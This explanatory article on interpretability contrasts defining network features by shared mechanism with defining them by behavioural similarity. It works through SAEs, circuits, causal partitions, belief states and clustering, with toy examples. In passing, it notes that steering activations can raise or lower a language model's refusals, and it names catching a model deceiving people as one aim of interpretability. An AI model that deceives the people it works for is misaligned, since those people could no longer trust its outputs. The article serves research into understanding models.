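# How interpretability defines learned features: by shared mechanism or by behavioural similarity

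## What is a feature, and what are the two ways of defining one?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs by examining their internal parts as well as their behaviour. Researchers in the field explain a network mostly in terms of features. For example, a vision network might have a feature for curves, and a language model might have one for French text. The term "feature" has no settled meaning. Some researchers reserve it for something the network computes with, so that every instance of a feature shares one mechanism or property. Others use it for a collection of activations, examples or components that behave alike. The two definitions often pick out the same things, but when they don't, an explanation can be wrong about what the network will do on inputs that nobody has tried.

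### Activations, directions and dictionaries

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. An activation is the list the network computes at one layer and position for a given input. In a language model, each position corresponds to a token, which is a word or a piece of one. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads, which move information between positions, and MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons), which transform the activation at each position separately. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the activation at any layer as the sum of the input's initial encoding and everything the components have added by that point. Because the activation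 is a sum, researchers can attribute parts of it to individual components.

Researchers use directions, rather than single neurons, as the unit of explanation. A neuron is one number in an activation, and while some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. An activation $h$ of $d$ numbers is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and a direction $\phi$ is a fixed pattern across all $d$ numbers. The projection $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the pattern is present in $h$. Steering means adding a multiple of $\phi$ to the activation while the network runs. It can change the output in a predictable way, for instance by making a language model more or less likely to refuse a request. The linear representation hypothesis holds that activations are roughly sums of such directions, one for each concept. Barez and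 colleagues treat it as a good approximation in some settings, with known counterexamples.

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks use this extra room. They trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. This is superposition, and it causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. For large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even in networks with more neurons than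 they need.

If activations are sums of many overlapping directions, one can try to recover the directions by training a second, simpler network on them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation $x$ and computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}.$$

Each entry of $f$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is that latent's direction. There are usually many more latents than dimensions in $x$. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda S(f)$, where $S$ penalises having many latents active, so that each activation is reconstructed as a sum of a few directions. A transcoder has the same form, but it is trained to predict the output of a network layer, usually an MLP block, from that layer's input. Its latents therefore approximate a step of the network's computation, and researchers can link them from layer to layer.

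### Circuits and interventions

Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean the organisation of activations, features and transformations that together produce a behaviour. Researchers usually describe a mechanism as a circuit, a subgraph of the network's computation whose nodes are components or latents and whose edges are flows of information.

To find which components belong in a circuit, researchers either estimate each component's effect or intervene on it. Attribution estimates how much a component contributed to an output. Researchers commonly run the network on an input and on an altered version of it, then multiply the difference in the component's activation by the gradient of the output. One backward pass covers every component, but the result is only a first-order approximation. Ablation is cruder and more direct. Researchers set a component's activation to zero, or to its average,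 and see what changes. An interchange intervention replaces part of the activation on one input with the same part from another input. If that part holds only an object's colour, the output should change as if only the colour had changed. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, researchers neutralise everything outside it and check how much of the behaviour survives. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

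These tools support claims of different strength. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal as an example. If an activation reliably accompanies refusals, that supports only the claim that refusal can be decoded from it. If changing the activation changes the refusal rate, that shows the effect of the change on the prompts tested. Neither result establishes that the activation is *the* refusal mechanism.

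### What the word refers to

Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature and found fault with each. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it includes "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two features, "cat" and "car". The second, a property that humans understand, is too narrow because a protein-folding network might depend on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet recognised. The third, which they had in mind when writing their paper, is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular and warned against settling on any definition too early. It is also hard to apply to the network being studied, because it refers to a larger one that may not exist. None of the three definitions specifies how a network computes the property or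 uses it.

Researchers also use "feature" inconsistently, sometimes for part of the network and sometimes for a property of the input. The philosopher Iwan Williams collected quotations from the field's founding papers in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*. In one paper, weights connect features, which places them inside the network, but a few pages later neurons recognise "dog related features", which places them in the image. *Toy Models* mostly uses the word for properties of the input, but also counts curve detectors, which are neurons, as a feature. Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle, the internal thing that does the representing (such as a neuron or a direction), from the content, what it represents (such as a curve or a dog's head). In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that what a model represents and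 which parts do the representing are separate research questions, and that conflating them leads researchers to talk past each other.

Recent papers still use "feature" in both senses. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in activation space, while *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes. Papers that define a feature as something inside the model also disagree about what that thing is. Joshi and colleagues list neurons, directions, dictionary elements and circuit nodes as things that interpretability papers call features. Barez and colleagues try to combine the two senses by defining a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and also has a causal bearing on it.

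The two definitions differ on what makes several inputs, activations or latents instances of one feature. Under the mechanism definition, they are instances of one feature if the same mechanism, or the same property that the network computes, is at work in every case. Under the behavioural definition, they are if they are alike in what activates them, what they do to the output, or how the rest of the network responds to them. Things can be alike in one of these ways and differ in another, so a behavioural grouping is only as clear as its stated standard of similarity. A reader's comment under *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* makes a closely related distinction between features that researchers find through local statistics and features that they find through the features' effect on the whole computation. An ordinary SAE finds the first kind, since its training uses activations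 and nothing downstream of them.

Joshi and colleagues discuss a case that suggests how much the two definitions can differ. A simple classifier can tell a word's part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model, with more than 97% accuracy, so activations for nouns are alike and differ from those for verbs. This does not establish that BERT uses the distinction. When researchers removed various linguistic properties from BERT's activations, the damage to its word predictions did not correlate with how accurately a classifier could read each property. A behavioural group such as "noun" can therefore be easy to find, but researchers have to intervene on the model to learn how much it relies on that group.

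### Eggs and cubes

Lawrence Chan, who formerly worked on interpretability, gives a toy example of a network that fits several descriptions at once. A vision-language model has to name the type of object in a picture. Blue eggs are "bleggs", blue cubes are "blubes", red eggs are "reggs" and red cubes are "rubes". In the example, researchers have examined the model on twenty pictures. The activation at one layer mainly represents how red the object is and how cube-like it is, and the next layer combines these two quantities to pick a word. Other properties have a small influence, so a furry surface, for example, might make "blegg" slightly more likely.

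Some invented numbers make the comparison easier. Let $r$ run from −1 (blue) to 1 (red) and $c$ from −1 (egg) to 1 (cube), and suppose the next layer outputs the word with the highest score:

$$\text{regg}: r-c, \quad \text{rube}: r+c, \quad \text{blegg}: -r-c, \quad \text{blube}: -r+c.$$

One could say that the layer has two features, redness and cubeness, which are the variables of the program that the network implements. One could equally say that it has four, a direction for each type of object. One could also say that it has twenty, one for each picture, since a complete table of what the network does on those pictures is a correct account of its behaviour on them.

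The two accounts agree on the twenty pictures but can differ on a new one. For an ordinary red cube, the two-property account gives $r=1$ and $c=1$, so "rube" wins with a score of 2. The four-class account also gives "rube", but only if someone establishes that the new cube belongs to the red-cube class, because the table has no entry for it. For a purple egg, with $r=0$ and $c=-1$, the two-property account predicts that "regg" and "blegg" tie at 1, with both cube words scoring much lower, and that a faint tinge of red or blue would break the tie. A purple egg belongs to none of the four classes. One could assign it to the nearest class, but the class labels don't supply a measure of nearness.

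An interchange intervention distinguishes the two accounts more clearly. If we run the network on a blue cube but replace $r$ with its value from a red egg, then on the two-property account $c$ stays at 1 and the output becomes "rube", a type that appears in neither picture. The four-class account has only whole types to swap, so it gives no reason to expect "rube". The accounts also differ in their geometry. If type vectors are sums of two properties, then $v_{rube}-v_{blube}$ should equal $v_{regg}-v_{blegg}$, because both differences contain only redness. Four unrelated classes need not satisfy this. In a real network, the equality would hold only approximately because of the lesser properties.

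An SAE trained on this layer would not necessarily find the two properties. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, with two active on any coloured shape. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, with only one active. The sparsity penalty favours the nine because their total activity is lower. If "blue" and "square" are unit directions at right angles, each present at strength 1, then two separate latents have a total activity of 2, while a single "blue square" latent along the diagonal reconstructs the same activation with $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. Chan guesses that as an SAE gets wider, its latents could go from representing the two properties to representing the four classes, and then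 the twenty individual pictures.

Evidence from real models is mixed. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a first and found that many latents decomposed into others. One for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others, which fits the guess. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found much more stability. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, and about 70% of the features at size 4K had matches in every larger SAE. Some broad features disappeared at middling sizes and came back at the largest. Their explanation uses an invented word, "sidewalktree", which saves effort for someone who always sees a sidewalk and a tree together but becomes a nuisance when a tree stands alone. Their proof that the underlying features are unique assumes that all combinations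 of features occur, at freely varying strengths. The example of eggs and cubes violates this assumption, because nothing in it is both red and blue. Persistence across sizes also doesn't establish that the network computes with a latent.

### From memorised cases to primitives

Chan places three descriptions of features on a spectrum. At one end, features are memorised cases. In the middle, they divide inputs into classes that the network treats similarly. At the other end, they are computational primitives, the variables and operations of the network's algorithm.

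Hardly anyone can claim to have reached the far end. Chan accepts only examples from toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, and even those have been hard to get right. One much-studied small network adds numbers modulo a fixed number. Its first analysts ran its MLP block on every possible input and concluded that the block multiplies sines and cosines. Chan later proposed that it does so through the identity $xy = (x+y)^2/4 - (x-y)^2/4$, with straight-line segments standing in for the squares. Further work, to which Chan contributed, found that the block instead approximates a trigonometric integral. The first analysis had fairly summarised what the block achieves, but not how it does so.

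Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and each level has its own mechanisms, none more real than the others. On this view, the right features depend on whether one wants to control a model, predict how it generalises or catch it deceiving people. That seems a fair warning against accepting only definitions at the far end of the spectrum. Some groupings are still better than others, because once somebody has chosen a level and a purpose, the colour swap can test a grouping by whether it produces "rube".

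Chan borrows a good practical argument for the middle of the spectrum from software testing. A tester who cannot try every input sorts the inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and tries a few from each. If researchers can confirm that a network's internals behave similarly within each of the four object types and differently between them, they can split a question such as whether doctored pictures can fool the network into four smaller ones. Memorised cases are also useful. A language model probably stores celebrities' birth dates one at a time, and there is no compact rule that would produce them.

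The argument depends heavily on the word "confirm". Suppose a few blue eggs get their label from their fur, through a separate route, rather than from colour and shape. Then successful tests on smooth bleggs, however many, would be no evidence about the furry ones. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look, weigh and feel the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

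### Wrong merges and wrong splits

A behavioural grouping can misdescribe mechanisms in two ways. A wrong merge is one group whose members come from different mechanisms, and a wrong split is several groups whose members all come from the same mechanism. Whether a grouping contains either error depends on how finely we distinguish mechanisms, because no two inputs produce quite the same computation at the level of individual numbers.

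Defining features by behavioural similarity can wrongly merge two mechanisms into one feature. Suppose a small network classifies years as leap years or not. For years between 1900 and 2030 it retrieves stored answers, and for all others it checks whether the year is divisible by four. It answers correctly on 1996, 2024 and 2096, so a researcher groups all three under one "leap year" feature. To test whether this feature covers the exception for century years, the researcher tries 1900, and the network correctly answers that it was not a leap year. The researcher would be wrong to conclude that the network has learned the exception, because it retrieved the answer for 1900. For 2100 it will check only divisibility by four and incorrectly answer "leap year".

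Suppose a network writes English plurals. A researcher finds three latents, one active on names of animals, one on tools and one on foods, and lists three pluralising features. This split is wrong because a single component adds the "s" in every case, and ablating it spoils "dogs", "hammers" and "carrots" together. Someone who thought that component was part of an animal feature, and adjusted it to stop the network writing "sheeps", could also damage the plurals of tools and foods. The four-class account of the eggs and cubes splits colour wrongly in the same way, since it puts reggs and rubes in separate classes although the network uses one computation of redness for both.

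## What does it mean for two activations to behave alike?

Grouping activations requires a standard of likeness, and different standards group the same activations differently. A standard is an equivalence relation if everything is equivalent to itself; if $a$ being equivalent to $b$ means that $b$ is equivalent to $a$; and if $a$ is equivalent to $c$ whenever $a$ is equivalent to $b$ and $b$ to $c$. An equivalence relation partitions a set into classes, with each member in exactly one class. "Produces the same output as" is an equivalence relation, but "produces nearly the same output as" fails the third property because small differences can add up to a large one across a chain of activations.

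### Eight activations, four partitions

Imagine a language model that handles refund requests. Its first token is "approve" or "refuse", and an explanation follows in the customer's language. A researcher examines part of one layer and finds three on/off signals there: $v$ is on if the message is polite, $h$ is on if it includes a receipt, and a third is on if it is in French. That makes eight possible activations. Half of all messages are polite, half include a receipt and half are in French, independently of one another. Let $u$ be 1 for a polite message and 0 for a rude one, and suppose that

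$$P(\text{approve}) = 0.1 + 0.3h + 0.5u.$$

On real messages $v$ always equals $u$, but the later layers don't use $v$. They get information about the customer's politeness from another part of the layer, which the researcher hasn't examined.

| Activations are alike if they share | Resulting classes |
|---|---|
| the language of the input | two: French, English |
| the probability of "approve" on real messages | four: one for each mix of politeness and receipt |
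| the probability of "approve" when the researcher sets the activation by hand | two: receipt, no receipt |
| the probabilities of all possible full replies | eight: every activation on its own |

On real messages, the model approves 75% of polite requests and 25% of rude ones. It approves 65% of requests with a receipt and 35% of those without, so the politeness signal $v$ predicts the output better than the receipt signal $h$ does. But if the researcher switches $v$ on while the model processes a rude message, $u$ is still 0 and the probability of approval does not change. When the researcher sets the activation by hand, the probability of approval averaged over all messages is $0.35 + 0.3h$, whatever the value of $v$.

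The second and third rows of the table correspond to two definitions from causal feature learning, a method for building causes out of raw measurements. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, developed it for images that influence a behaviour $T$, such as a person's response or a neuron's firing. Their observational partition puts images $i$ and $j$ in the same class if $P(T \mid I=i) = P(T \mid I=j)$. Their causal partition instead requires $P(T \mid man(I=i)) = P(T \mid man(I=j))$, where $man(I=i)$ means changing the image to $i$ without changing anything else. They illustrate the difference with a barometer, which predicts the weather well, but moving its needle doesn't improve the weather.

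The two probabilities come apart when some hidden variable $H$ influences both the image and the behaviour:

$$P(T \mid I=i) = \sum_H P(T \mid i,H)\,P(H \mid i), \qquad P(T \mid man(I=i)) = \sum_H P(T \mid i,H)\,P(H).$$

Only the weights on $H$ differ, because seeing $i$ is evidence about $H$ and setting $i$ by hand is not. In the refund model, the hidden variable is politeness, the examined part of the layer replaces the image, and the behaviour is the first token.

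### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

Researchers can usually learn something about the causal partition from observation alone, which saves them from intervening on every activation. Chalupka and colleagues proved that, among all the probability distributions that give a particular observational partition, almost all have a causal partition that is a coarsening of it (the Causal Coarsening Theorem). In those cases, merging observational classes, without splitting any, gives the causal classes. A researcher can therefore intervene on one representative of each observational class and then merge the classes whose representatives had the same effect. In the refund model, this merges the four observational classes into two.

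"Almost all" means all except a set of measure zero, which takes up no volume in the space of possible distributions, just as a line has no area. A small change to the refund model produces an exception. If politeness added 0.3 instead of 0.5, the model would approve polite requests without a receipt and rude requests with one equally often, 40% of the time, so the two would fall into one observational class. Yet setting the activation by hand would give approval rates of 25% for the first and 55% for the second, so the observational class would wrongly merge them even when judged by effects.

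Only an exact coincidence breaks the theorem, but a near coincidence can still mislead a researcher. If politeness added 0.31, the theorem would hold, but a researcher with a few hundred messages couldn't tell 40% from 41% and would probably merge the two groups anyway. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, also point out that the result matters only to someone who accepts this notion of volume as a guide to which distributions are likely. A trained network is not drawn at random from the space of distributions. If $H$ stands for the whole input, each activation is a fixed function of $H$, so every $P(i \mid H)$ is exactly 0 or 1. Such distributions form a set with zero volume, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them in particular.

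Chalupka and colleagues also found that labels learned from natural images were unreliable for altered ones. They generated images in which a horizontal bar caused the behaviour and a vertical bar only predicted it, then trained a network to change the behaviour by altering the image. When trained only on the natural images and their causal labels, the network failed almost 40% of the time. After twenty rounds of testing altered images and retraining the network on the results, the failure rate fell to about 6%.

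### Setting part of a state and setting all of it

A signal can predict the output without affecting it only if the relevant information also reaches the output by another route. If $T$ depends on $H$ only through $I$, then $P(T \mid i,H) = P(T \mid i)$, so both sums above reduce to $P(T \mid i)$ and the observational and causal partitions are the same.

For a transformer, this happens when $I$ is the complete state through which all later computation passes. The residual stream is the only channel between components at different layers and positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains, and attention heads take information from the current position and all earlier ones. For the next token, the complete state after a given layer is therefore the residual stream at that layer for all positions so far. Later computation can bypass a few latents, one head's output or the stream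 at a single position. For a longer reply, the complete state must also include the early-layer states of previous positions, because each new token starts again at the first layer and attention heads use those states to process it.

If a researcher replaces the complete state on one refund request with the one from another, the model gives the second request's answer. This result is certain in advance, so it doesn't show which part of the state mattered. On real messages, $v$ and $u$ always agree, so observation can't show which of the two signals the later layers use. To find out, the researcher has to create a mismatch by changing one signal and leaving the other alone.

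### Histories with the same future

The last row of the table groups activations by everything the model might go on to write. The same idea, applied to sequences of observations, is the basis of computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of statistical physics. Chalupka and colleagues built on this theory. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) define two histories as equivalent if they give the same probabilities for every possible future, and call the resulting classes the causal states of the process. One can find these states by first grouping the histories that give the same probabilities for the next symbol, then subdividing each group by the next two symbols, then by three, and so on. Once we know the causal state, the rest of the history adds nothing to the prediction. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that no coarser grouping predicts as well,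 and that this grouping is essentially unique.

The word "causal" is misleading here. Shalizi and Crutchfield use it in what they call an extremely weak sense, meaning that one kind of event regularly follows another. Their definition of causal states involves no interventions, so these states belong with the observational partition, but with the whole future in place of the single behaviour $T$.

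Two histories can lead to the same next-token prediction but different predictions for later tokens. For example, suppose a process produces a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. If we join it at an unknown point in the cycle and see "01", the 0 can't be the random bit, because the random bit is always followed by a 0. The next token must therefore be the random bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the token after that is certainly 0.

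If we see "10" instead, there are two equally likely explanations. Either the 0 was the random bit, in which case "01" comes next, or the 1 was the random bit, in which case a 1 comes next and then a new random bit. The next token is again 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the token after that is 0 only if the second explanation is right and the new random bit is 0, which has probability ¼. A researcher who grouped activations by next-token output would put "01" and "10" together, but after one more token the two histories would lead to different next-token predictions. Causal states don't have this problem, because if two histories share a causal state and the same symbol follows both, the longer histories also share a causal state.

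### Belief states in transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use this process as an illustration and ask whether transformers keep such histories apart. Their data came from hidden Markov models, which move at random between a few hidden states and produce a token at each step. An ideal predictor keeps track of a belief state, meaning the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. If $\eta$ is the belief state and $T^{(x)}$ is the matrix of probabilities for producing token $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another, then seeing $x$ changes the belief state to

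$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. In the process above, the belief state after "01" is certainty that the random bit comes next, and after "10" it is an even split between the other two hidden states. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* uses a broader definition, under which a belief state (2025) is any summary of the history that predicts the future as well as the history itself.

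Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states, whose possible belief states form a fractal. They then fitted a linear map from the residual stream to the correct belief states, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs and refitted the map, it sent every point to the centre. But belief states and next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent for that process, so the result can't show which of the two the network represents.

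They therefore also used a process that generates two random bits followed by their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token probabilities. Distances between activations correlated much better with distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$) than with distances between next-token probabilities ($R^2 = 0.31$). The linear map worked only when they combined the activations from all layers. This fits the point about complete states, because a distinction that doesn't affect the next token need not remain in the last layer for later positions to use it. They can get it from earlier layers.

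Large language models develop similar representations for processes that appear only in a prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear maps from the activations recovered the belief states with peak $R^2$ values between 0.83 and 0.99. Predictions stayed about as good when the researchers replaced the belief part of an activation with a value for the correct belief state, but became much worse when they used an unrelated belief state. This intervention is important because accurate prediction alone would have been weak evidence about the mechanism. On four representative processes, one of the models predicted about as accurately as a rule that uses only the last 4 to 11 letters, and Balcells and colleagues stress that equal accuracy doesn't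 establish that the mechanism is the same. They leave open whether the belief part affects predictions beyond the current token. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this kind of intervention to transformers that model interacting agents.

### Stable regions and activation plateaus

All of these relations require exact equality, and in a real network hardly any two activations have exactly the same effect. Kinney and Watson suppose that the probability of dying before 50 is 0.026 for people made to smoke Marlboros, 0.024 for people made to smoke other brands and 0.001 for non-smokers. Exact equality gives three classes, although two are enough for most purposes. Kinney and Watson propose grouping causes by whether they are the best choice for someone with particular goals. Interpretability researchers more often accept a tolerance, but then the relation is no longer transitive unless the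 activations happen to fall into well-separated groups.

There is some evidence that different activations can produce nearly the same output. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations of two prompts after the first layer, at the last position, and moved in 50 steps along the straight line between them. At each step, they inserted the intermediate activation into the first prompt's run and measured how far the final layer's activation had moved. For pairs such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output barely changed at first, jumped near the middle and then barely changed again. They call the stretches with little change stable regions. Over 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and in models with more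 training, while in untrained models the output changed at an almost constant rate. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

Janiak and colleagues also compared stable regions with polytopes. In an MLP block made of simple on/off units, a polytope is a set of activations for which the same units are on, and inside it the block computes a single linear function. Hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign between the two ends of a path that seemed to cross only one boundary between stable regions. They concluded that a stable region contains many polytopes. If so, activations can have nearly the same effect while switching on different sets of units. But their count covers the whole path, so it doesn't show where the signs changed. *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, a study of GPT-2 Large, found that sign changes became denser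 at the boundary, so some of the counted changes, perhaps most, may have happened there rather than inside the stable regions.

Janiak and colleagues suggest that stable regions follow differences in meaning, but their evidence for this is weaker. The pairs with the smoothest paths consistently shared their last token, even when the passages had nothing else in common, and the pairs with the sharpest jumps had different last tokens. After one layer, the activation at the last position probably still reflects mostly the token there. The rest of the first prompt also stayed in place, so they compared activations within one context rather than complete states.

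Later work examined how the flat stretches, or activation plateaus, arise. In GPT-2 Large, each successive layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary. Holding the MLP outputs constant along the path removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. Other experiments suggest that networks actively undo disturbances. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector to the residual stream and found that the disturbed stream turned back toward its original direction over the following layers. The disturbance also shrank along the direction of the added vector. Later layers adding large vectors of their own could explain the first result, but not the second. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) describes a similar self-correcting tendency in Llama 3.1 8B, but cautions that its artificial jumps in activation may not resemble subtler changes.

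### Which differences does a network correct?

A network that uses superposition would benefit from correcting small disturbances, because interference between features would spoil the computation if it built up from layer to layer. A useful correction would suppress the interference but preserve real features, so the network should be more sensitive to changes along feature directions than to changes along mixtures of them.

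Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They rotated activations at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping their length fixed, and recorded how far they had to go before a late layer responded strongly. They repeated this for mixtures of two directions. Let $x$ and $y$ be the disturbance along each direction, as a fraction of what it takes to break the plateau along that direction alone. They fitted the breaking points to the curve

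$$x^p + y^p = 1.$$

If $p=2$, only the overall size of the disturbance matters after this rescaling, and neither direction is special. If $p$ is greater than 2, a disturbance that mixes the two directions has to be larger to have the same effect. They also showed that with $p=2$ a network can't have more special directions than its activations have dimensions, which superposition would require.

The researchers' best candidates for features were differences between the average activations for contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For these, the median $p$ was 2.30, and $p$ stayed above 2 in six models. SAE directions had a median of 2.19. For random directions, $p$ was about 2, as it was for differences between randomly paired activations, which are the stricter comparison. The effect is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has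 to go $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as far as either one alone, so $p=2.3$ means about 5% further. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, which means 12 to 15% further. It fell towards 2 as the researchers turned away from the true features, so the effect in language models might be stronger than these measurements show if the candidates are imperfect.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus could have other explanations. Training could produce a general robustness, or the network could be moving unusual activations back towards their usual range without using any fixed directions as features. In preliminary experiments, they searched for the directions with the highest $p$ and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. A high $p$ is evidence that the network responds to a direction differently from its mixtures, but it doesn't establish that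 the direction is a feature.

### Same effect, different parts

If error correction brings two complete states to exactly the same point at some layer, the network processes them identically from there on, so they share a mechanism after that layer, whatever happened before it. If they agree only in the output, they may not share a mechanism at any layer. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the exclusive-or process perfectly, but a linear map can't recover the belief states from it as it can from the trained transformer. They also didn't test whether the trained transformer has a circuit that updates the belief states by the formula above.

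The same gap can exist within a single network. Suppose the refund model approves any request that activates either of two latents, one for damaged goods and one for late delivery. A customer who writes about a broken vase and another who writes about a late parcel get the same reply, and nothing later in the conversation depends on the difference. The two complete states then have the same next token, the same futures and the same effect when a researcher transplants them whole, so every output-based relation in this section puts them in one class. To tell them apart, the researcher has to intervene on their parts. Ablating the latent for damaged goods turns the reply about the vase into a refusal and leaves the reply about the parcel unchanged. Causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm, also starts from interventions on parts.

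## Do clusters of nearby activations match units the model uses?

Comparing activations by their effects takes many runs of the model. Collecting activations once and grouping those that lie close together takes less computation, but does not by itself show whether the model uses the resulting groups.

### K-means

The simplest method is K-means clustering. A researcher chooses a number of clusters $K$ and starts with $K$ points, called centroids. The algorithm assigns each activation to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of the activations assigned to it, and repeats until little changes. Every activation ends up in exactly one cluster, so K-means divides the activations into clusters even when they form one continuous cloud.

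Replacing each activation with its centroid gives a crude reconstruction. An SAE that may use only one latent at a time works in almost the same way. Since

$$\|x-\mu_k\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2\mu_k^\top x + \|\mu_k\|^2$$

and $\|x\|^2$ is the same for every centroid, the nearest centroid is the one with the highest value of $\mu_k^\top x - \tfrac12\|\mu_k\|^2$. This amounts to a linear encoder with weights $\mu_k$ and a bias, plus a rule that keeps only the highest score. The decoder then outputs $\mu_k$. The main difference is that an SAE latent can be active to any degree, so it covers a whole line of points rather than just one.

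Stefan Heimersheim used this similarity to ask whether SAEs reconstruct activations well because activations are sums of features, or merely because activations form clumps. In an informal experiment on Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512 numbers per activation, K-means with about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters explained 72 to 87% of the variance. Basic SAEs did about as well, and better ones often exceeded 90%. An earlier version of the result looked worse for SAEs, but it used a mismatched definition of explained variance. Heimersheim doesn't consider the corrected result evidence for or against SAEs.

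The result weakens one argument for SAEs. Explaining 80% of the variance can't by itself show that activations are sums of features, because K-means explains as much without adding anything up. The significance of 80% also depends on the shape of the data. Heimersheim's first attempt at a control with random data gave 70 to 85%, using code that Heimersheim hadn't checked. Noise spread evenly over 512 dimensions couldn't produce that result, because information theory limits $2^{14}$ (about 16,000) centroids to explaining $1-2^{-28/512}$ of its variance, or less than 4%. A proper control would need random data spread as unevenly as the real activations.

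Even perfect reconstruction would not show whether the clusters match units the model uses. As with the eggs and cubes, a few properties and a long list of their combinations can both describe the same activations. A researcher would have to swap a single property to see which description fits the network.

### Regions with an internal structure

K-means describes each cluster only by its centre. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, used a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), which also describes how activations vary around each centre. It treats every activation as if it came from one of $K$ regions:

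$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon.$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centroid of region $k$. The columns of $W_k$ are the few directions along which activations in that region mostly vary, and $z$ holds the coordinates along them, with a standard normal prior. The last term is independent noise in each dimension, with variances $\Psi$. Each region is therefore a stretched cloud with covariance $C_k = W_kW_k^\top + \Psi$. Rotating the columns of $W_k$ gives the same cloud, so only the subspace they span is meaningful.

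Training starts from K-means centroids and adjusts the parameters to make the observed activations as likely as possible. If $\pi_k$ is the weight of region $k$, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the normal density, the probability that an activation belongs to region $k$ is

$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_i \pi_i\,\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_i, C_i)}.$$

For example, two regions in two dimensions might have equal weights and a noise variance of 1. Region A contains activations about films. Its centroid is $(0,0)$ and $W_A = (3,0)^\top$, so its variance is 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. Region B contains activations about emotions. Its centroid is $(6,0)$ and $W_B = (0,3)^\top$, so its variance is 1 horizontally and 10 vertically.

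K-means with these centroids would assign the activation $(4,0)$ to region B, whose centroid is 2 away, rather than region A, whose centroid is 4 away. The MFA divides each squared distance by the region's variance in that direction, which gives $16/10 = 1.6$ for A and $4/1 = 4$ for B. The odds in favour of A are then $e^{(4-1.6)/2}$, about 3.3 to 1, so $R_A$ is 0.77. Within region A, the best estimate of the coordinate $z$ is $3 \times 4/10 = 1.2$, which reconstructs the activation as $(3.6,0)$.

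To steer towards a centroid, Shafran and colleagues replace $x$ with $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha\mu_k$. Moving halfway towards B's centroid takes our activation to $(5,0)$, where B is the more likely region, with a probability of 0.68. To change the activation within region A instead, they would add a multiple of $W_A$. Subtracting $W_A$ gives $(1,0)$, which is still in the film region.

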